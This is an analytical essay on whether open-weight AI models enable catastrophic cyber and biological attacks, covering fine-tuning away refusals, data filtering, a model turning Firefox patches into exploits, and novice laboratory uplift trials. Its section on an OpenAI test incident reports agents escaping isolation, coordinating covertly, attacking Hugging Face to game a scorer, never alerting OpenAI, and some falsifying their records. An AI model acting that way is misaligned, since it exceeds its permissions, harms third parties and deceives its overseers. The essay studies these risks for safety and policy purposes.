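OpenAI wanted to know what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They also tested a version that hardly ever refused requests.

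They trained the biology version to use a web browser while working on biology problems. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, with o3's refusals switched off, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. On tests from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of its improvement came from using the browser and no longer refusing requests, with less from new biological knowledge.

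The hacking version improved even less. The researchers trained it on 264 practice exercises and tested it on harder, professional-level ones, where its small gain was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking. Several other methods, including a scaffold that chose among possible next steps, added no more than four points each.

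OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing models. The comparison supports that conclusion for August 2025, and may overstate gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because the researchers did not give those models the same training. The comparison is weaker evidence about absolute danger. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, but as a precaution it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The study also used small training sets and basic scaffolds. The researchers warned that if every developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of small increases in capability could take open-weight models past a dangerous threshold without any single release standing out.

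Karnofsky's worry about later enhancements also applies to further training, because an attacker who kept a copy of gpt-oss can now use better training methods, more data and stronger teacher models than OpenAI had in 2025.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning can bring back what a developer has trained a model to hide, it may be better never to teach the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in biology by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. In the milder filter, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

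The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores in other subjects did not fall.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining have generally failed within several hundred. The researchers also trained some models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them even harder to teach, but this did not help and often raised their scores.

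These were small models without chat training, and multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of danger. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 300 million tokens is not much, since anyone who can run 100 steps of training can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The biology, chemistry and hacking questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly hazardous material would require more expertise. But good data may be getting easier to obtain. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at Alibaba, describes synthesising large amounts of specialist material to train a cybersecurity model.

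Filtering out only part of the biology data seems to achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such cut. Most facts probably appear in many documents, so half of the documents may be enough to learn them. OpenAI pointed out an encouraging implication, that an attacker may not gain much by simply adding the biology text back.

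### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering on a far more capable model, this time to limit its hacking ability. According to the company's account, relayed in Maier's launch commentary *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company traced this to security material in its general coding data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the released version but kept the ordinary coding tasks. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

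Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which the model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
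| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it, so by this test Moonshot kept its promise. But post-training had added 57 points to K3's score, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. Someone who tested K3 on its release would have seen it fail two-thirds of these tasks. A few months later, the same base model solved four-fifths of them, even though its developer was trying to limit that ability.

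This does not fully test the method in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot started from K3 and its cuts could affect only the later training, not what K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the first day of pretraining might have done more, but there is good reason to doubt that it would do enough. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Exploiting a software flaw takes some of that knowledge, but it also takes reading unfamiliar code, forming a guess, running a test and trying again, which every good programmer does. In 2025 gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general, and K3.1 Pro had much more training on long tasks. To filter out the whole ability, a developer would have to remove much of what customers pay for.

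The two scores also don't show how hard it would be for an outsider to recover the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot's unfiltered version shows that security data can produce them. An attacker might not try, since DeepSeek's model already scored higher than the one Moonshot released.

### Can documents put the knowledge back?

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of one biology paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summary with the question. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics stopped them from using the summaries. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined supplied documents with further training.

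So a scaffold with a search tool can undo part of what filtering achieves, without further training. It is less clear how much this matters, because the researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the summary, and they note that anyone with such a search tool could look up the answer without a model. The danger lies in a model's help with harder work, such as finding the relevant papers among thousands, noticing where they conflict and fitting them to a particular problem. A 6.9-billion-weight model can do little of that. A frontier model can do much more, so I expect filtering to protect less as general ability rises, though no experiment here has tested this directly.

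Documents also help with some subjects more than others. Browsing substantially improved gpt-oss's biology scores, but in the hacking exercises it turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Documents can supply missing facts more easily than missing skill, and they are a poor substitute for hands-on laboratory experience, much of which nobody has written down.

### Why it matters that nobody can recall the weights

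If a new technique makes an old hosted model dangerous, the developer can still add a filter, limit the technique to customers it trusts or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and give only trusted users a database of the knowledge that was filtered out.

None of this works after the weights are public. Licence conditions would not stop a criminal, and Kimi K3's licence permits modification and redistribution, with conditions mainly for large businesses, according to the technology news site TechInformed. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by the news site The Decoder, says the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Honest users also benefit from this permanence, because no company can take away a tool they depend on. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations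 find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

The safety buffer for an open-weight model therefore has to cover later training methods and data as well as later scaffolds. An error in this buffer matters little while better open-weight models keep arriving, since attackers will switch to those. It matters more if developers stop releasing them, because the last public weights would then be the best starting point available, and anyone with enough money and skill could keep improving them.

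## Can released models already support catastrophic cyberattacks?

An open-weight model can now turn a published security fix into a working attack on a popular web browser, at a price a small criminal group could afford. Attackers are also using AI more than before. But a catastrophic cyberattack takes several further steps, and nobody has publicly shown a released model completing all of them.

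### What would make a cyberattack catastrophic?

The harm from a cyberattack depends on how many systems it reaches, how long the attackers keep access, what those systems control and how quickly the victims recover. A fault that stops card payments across a country for an afternoon is widespread but brief. Cutting the power to a single region for several weeks in winter could kill many people, because heating, water pumps and hospitals need electricity.

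Financial damage alone is a poor guide to whether a cyberattack is catastrophic. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, ten times the threshold in California's law. Yet the shipping company Maersk, one of the worst-hit victims, rebuilt its network in about ten days, and the world economy absorbed the loss.

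A cyberattack can reasonably be called catastrophic if it kills people on a large scale or disables systems a country depends on for longer than people can cope without them. To cause this much harm, an attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), get it onto many machines, hold those machines while defenders respond, and use them to do damage that is hard to reverse. Most published tests of AI models cover finding flaws and writing exploits, which researchers can study safely on isolated computers.

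### From a published fix to a working attack

When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the fix often becomes public before users receive it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the changed code under an ordinary-sounding description and ships it in a later release. In the meantime, anyone who recognises the change as a security fix can work out the flaw and attack people still using the old version. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise.

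*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether an open-weight model could do this work. The model was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, and at first gave access only to selected security partners.

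The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. The model had to build a web page that, once opened, would read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without another click. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told the model in one opening instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. After that, the model chose which flaws to use and how to combine them, with no human help.

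GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. The compute cost about $1,000 per version.

That price excludes much of the human work. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. People also picked the target and defined success. An attacker starting from scratch would probably spend an amount between the two figures to get a first working exploit.

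The six successes are also not fully independent. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on the same additional unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered in every attempt. Without it, the model had only limited control of the browser and could not reach the user's files. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. It is unclear whether similar attacks would work on that version. However, besides working backwards from a fix, the model found an unpublished flaw, which is usually harder.

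The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after roughly another $100,000 worth of compute. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether such models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the experiments. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with their finding.

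Closed models had reached this level earlier. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2026, its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 more from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public. By October, GLM-5.3 had produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). So for exploit writing, the second premise does not depend on future enhancement, because GLM-5.3 had the ability within weeks of its release, with only a simple scaffold.

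### What attackers did in autumn 2026

Since September, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but the agency found nothing novel in them, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

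The FBI's warning of 5 December is more worrying. Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. A cyberattack is most likely to become catastrophic when it hits infrastructure. Still, attackers who target an electricity company may not be able to cut off the power, since they may get no further than the office computers.

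Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), citing figures from the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the number of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. Attackers still ignore the great majority of flaws, which suggests that a shortage of known flaws was not holding them back.

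*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list compiled from published reports, shows a similar rise. It counts 177 attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI reportedly carried out attack work itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 the year before. Part of the increase may come from closer attention by security firms and the press, and the list's compilers class only about half of all entries as confirmed.

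Other evidence shows little change in the harm to ordinary people. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced one. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released.

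Lambert's observation counts against the claim that releasing such a model leads immediately to disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what happens later. The September poll came just as the British agency began to see its rise, and Lambert wrote before most of the attacks that the FBI describes could have come to light. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it privately. The groups best able to mount a catastrophic attack may be governments, which have reasons to hold that ability in reserve.

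### Hundreds of agents acting together

One agent breaking into one browser falls far short of a national emergency. A much larger attack would probably need many agents working on many targets. The best evidence so far of what many agents can do together comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what went wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

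Some of the tasks were impossible because the given flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software, and began leaving each other messages there. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

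The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had found a universal cheat within four hours. They held back from using it because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented that check.

One agent coordinated the group's work by sending out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of these on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the rest could learn from the results. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

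By contrast, in the machine-learning competitions that Brilliantov and colleagues ran, three agents that could message each other did worse than one. One likely reason for the difference is that the search for a way to cheat was easy to split into separate experiments, and a single success would have helped every agent. Hacking many targets at once has the same structure, so a swarm may be more useful for cyberattacks than for ordinary engineering.

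The models' safety training had some effect, but not enough to stop the hacking. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often noted in their reasoning that hacking a real company was outside their assignment, and most continued anyway. One kept using its access but did not delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems, citing "huge ethical risks". None alerted OpenAI.

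The investigation has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices with far more text than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their own record. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the text indicates any omission important to its conclusions.

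A more basic limit is that the incident involved models that the public could not download. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The swarm also ran on OpenAI's computers, whereas a criminal would have to pay for the compute or steal it. If each of 700 agents cost as much as one of Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox, the bill would be very roughly $700,000 for up to two days, which a government or a large ransomware gang could afford. It is less certain that an open-weight model would coordinate as well as OpenAI's prototype, and no published experiment has tested this at a similar scale.

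### Amodei's botnet estimate

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one attacker controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and he uses the estimate to argue that the whole industry should slow down.

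He presents it as a worry about a swarm that is more capable than the one in July and similarly willing to break rules. He bases it on that incident and on his view that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI now does much of the work of building the next generation. The essay includes no calculation to show how he gets from there to a botnet or to a period of 6 to 12 months.

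Independent evidence supports rapid progress in hacking. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had observed since it began testing. The July incident also makes the assumption about misaligned behaviour hard to dismiss, at least for that generation of models.

The step from many capable agents to lasting control of the internet is the weak part. Controlling "the entire internet", taken literally, would require exploits for phones, servers and routers from many manufacturers, and months of recent work on AI hacking have produced nothing close to that in public. GLM-5.3 succeeded against one browser and failed against another. A botnet of many millions of neglected devices is easier to imagine. An industry expert quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* singles out old security cameras, door-access panels and building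 controls, whose owners rarely update them and often don't know exactly what they have.

Keeping an attack going would be harder still, because internet providers can block traffic and manufacturers can send out updates. OpenAI's swarm faded after many of its agents' runs ended on 12 July. To outlast a shutdown, agents would have to copy their model to other computers, and the strongest models need more memory than almost any hijacked camera or home computer has. They could instead leave behind simple malware, which would keep running without them but could not adapt to what defenders did next. The memory limit makes the scenario harder but does not rule it out, since a group that controlled a few well-equipped data centres might get round it.

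Amodei's dates also concern frontier models, since he had in mind a swarm escaping from a leading developer. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that gap persists and Amodei is right, people could download a model with the necessary ability sometime between about September 2027 and April 2028. Someone building a botnet would only need the model to follow orders, so it would not have to be misaligned.

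### How close are public models?

For cyberattacks, the second premise holds only up to a point well short of catastrophe. A public model can find flaws and write exploits for widely used software with little human help. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular also saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks. The model violated instructions in separate tests, which may make it less reliable for an attacker.

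Nobody has shown a public model spreading an attack across a large part of a country's computers and keeping control of them. SecurityWeek reported that turning even Mythos Preview's Windows exploits into a real campaign "still requires further work". Saxe expects AI to help with that work too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a privately run model that helps with many tasks could change their business more than one that excels at exploits. One person could then manage teams of agents as they break into networks, stay there and spread. This is plausible, and the rise in attacks since September fits it. But the British agency found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, which suggests that attackers have so far gained mostly in speed and volume.

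There is the least evidence that released models can support the final step, causing lasting damage to something like a power grid. Industrial equipment differs from site to site, operators can often run it by hand, and knowing how to exploit a browser is little help in breaking a turbine. A released model might still make such an attack possible sooner by helping an experienced government team than by helping a beginner, because the team would already have the necessary knowledge of industrial equipment.

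Defenders can use the same models. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. Mozilla's experience supports the broader view that such tools help defenders. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) describes much more comprehensive coverage of a kind of flaw that the company's older automated methods had struggled to find. Such efforts have contributed to a sharp rise in discoveries. In *Disclosed CVEs* (2026), Emberson counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

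Every published fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs, so defenders gain only if users install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an exploit from a fix. Developers can narrow this gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, although models are getting better at working out what changed from the finished program.

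Where updates arrive quickly, a released model can become less dangerous over time even though its weights stay the same. Up-to-date copies of Firefox no longer contain the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 kept finding, so an attacker would have to find another, perhaps with a better scaffold or more training. But phones and routers often go weeks or months without a fix, as KIberblick notes, and some industrial equipment never gets one. Access to AI therefore helps defenders least with many of the systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

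## Can released models already help make biological weapons?

Open-weight models now outscore expert biologists on written questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI help finished the work no more often than novices with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a sizeable effect, so it is still unclear whether a released model would decisively help someone make a biological weapon.

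### Why biology differs from hacking

An AI agent can find a software flaw, write the exploit and run it, all on a computer. To make a biological weapon, somebody has to obtain materials, keep living cells healthy, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and repeat it until it works. A model can advise on each step, but a person or a robot has to do the work. Suppliers, colleagues or the police could also notice the work.

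The harm is also harder to undo. Mozilla can repair a browser within days and send the repair to its users, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute, while a contagious disease keeps spreading. An attacker could fail many times and still start an irreversible pandemic by succeeding once, so even a small increase in the chance of success matters a great deal.

The danger is also harder to measure, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes what developers do instead. They can compare a new model's test scores with those of a model they already consider safe, or test the new model on one skill that experts think attackers struggle with. They can also have novices simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and compare how often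 they succeed. Simulations give the most direct evidence but take far more time and people.

### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones and no others. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR.

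Downloadable models have since surpassed the experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with twelve others.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
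| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% |

The comparison with experts is rough because, on at least two of the tests, the experts answered only questions matched to their own fields, which if anything favoured them. Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test, so withdrawing any single model would make little difference. Most of the models also answer dangerous questions readily. When Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk requests that a model should decline, ten of the 13 declined 36% or fewer, and this was before anyone had tried to train the refusals away.

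A model that scores highly won't necessarily help a novice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) with 57 novices, who worked on biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

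The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the participants were not using them as effectively as possible. AI made no clear difference on a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. So part of the benefit may come from finding the right source, which an experienced colleague could also do.

### In the laboratory

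*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

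The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from the stock. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

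The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect, since AI did not turn the average novice into a competent virologist in eight weeks. The participants also received a working laboratory and all the materials, so they did not have to solve some of an attacker's hardest problems.

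### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Better models may not help novices much if the novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, but they will help more if the cause was bad advice from the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out which explanation is right.

They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer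 make several of those mistakes.

This weakens the argument that skill is the main barrier, but most people with a workable plan still failed. Those who found the right plan may also have been more capable than the rest. If so, giving everyone correct advice would not raise the overall success rate to 41%.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They say the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills.

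The Active Site trial supports part of this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But after eight weeks in a free laboratory, only about 6% of all participants had completed the core tasks. A beginner may learn each skill fairly quickly and still find the whole sequence very difficult, because one bad step can ruin the rest.

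### A planning exercise with open-weight models

Reflection AI also ran a small trial of open-weight models with 20 people who had no scientific education, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. With only the model to help them, they had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus that had once caused a pandemic. An expert scored the plans. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help.

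The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. It only compares the two models, and even that comparison is uncertain. Beam refuses high-risk requests more often than Kimi K3, which may explain some of the difference, and an attacker could train those refusals away.

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI treats this score as an outlier, but it may be the most important result in the trial for security, because an attack needs only one capable person. Producing a working virus takes much more than a good plan, and nobody tested whether this person's plan would succeed.

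Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially add to the risk from comparable open-weight models. This comparison, like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, can miss a gradual rise in the danger from all models.

### Specialised tools and robots

Some biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how proteins fold or to design new ones, and anyone can download several of them. A scaffold could let a general model operate these tools for a person who doesn't know how. None of the trials above tested this combination, so there is little evidence of how much it would add. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of extra scaffolding. They also note that newer biology systems such as Biomni Lab make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing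 protocols.

There is more evidence about scaffolds with ordinary programming tools. Reflection AI let the 13 open-weight models write and run code to solve ten DNA design problems, and 11 of the models solved all ten at least once in three attempts. Novices in the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored 78% on a similar task with AI and 17% without it. A scaffold can therefore do some of the computer work that used to require training.

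Laboratory robots could also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote programs for a robot that joins pieces of DNA, a routine procedure. After researchers showed the model its programming errors, the robot produced the intended result in all three runs. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a common cloning method, and the method's efficiency rose 79-fold over several rounds of experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes an OpenAI model that designed experiments for an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks.

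These results make it risky to assume that the need for hands-on skill will always protect people. But the results all come from routine work by professionals with good equipment. A company that rents out robot time can also check what its customers are making. For now, automation would probably help someone who already has a laboratory much more than someone without one.

### What the developers treat as crossed

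According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety frameworks often include a threshold for when a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards because of this risk since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One reason, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, was that the model had notably helped novices in the company's own trials on acquiring such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a precautionary "High" rating. Neither company had shown that its model would enable a novice to acquire a weapon.

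A higher threshold covers help for more capable groups, such as a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to be below it, but seems to have relied mostly on a written trial in which the model came very close to the limit. The company has since reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording leaves out models that might help in ways other than substituting for scarce human experts.

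CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic also blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. The same research can have legitimate purposes, so these cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic could see and stop the work only because it hosted the model.

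### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about who the attacker would be. People who find the laboratory trial reassuring usually have a novice in mind, and for novices the written tests seem to overstate how much AI helps. Others worry more about a trained biologist who lacks one or two specialised skills. Such a person could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI seems to help experts more than it helped their novices. None of the trials described here included people like this.

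A more decisive trial would use current open-weight models with their refusals trained away and specialised tools attached. It would recruit biologists from neighbouring fields as well as novices, and have them complete a whole harmless project, including getting the materials. If the trial found that AI made no difference, and was precise enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate, the sceptics would be largely right about those models. If the AI group succeeded several times as often, that would be strong evidence that released models give serious help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

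If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows that such a trial would need about 320 participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had. A trial of trained biologists could be smaller because they would succeed more often. The researchers should also report how the best participants did, because one very capable person may barely change the average. NIST, the US standards agency, is accepting comments on draft guidance for this work until 22 February 2027.

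### How far the premise holds

Released models are already close to a dangerous biological capability in knowledge and routine computer work, but it is unproven whether they are close in practice. The best laboratory evidence comes from closed models that are more than a year old, and Reflection AI's own laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

Confidence is higher for cyberattacks because researchers can watch a model carry out much of the attack. Government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network and, as TechInformed reported, judged that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had initial access. The main doubt about cyberattacks is whether an attacker could turn a break-in into lasting, widespread damage. In biology, researchers don't yet know whether a model's help would change who can make a weapon at all. That uncertainty is a reason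 to be less confident in the premise, but it isn't evidence against it.

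## How far do open-weight models trail the frontier?

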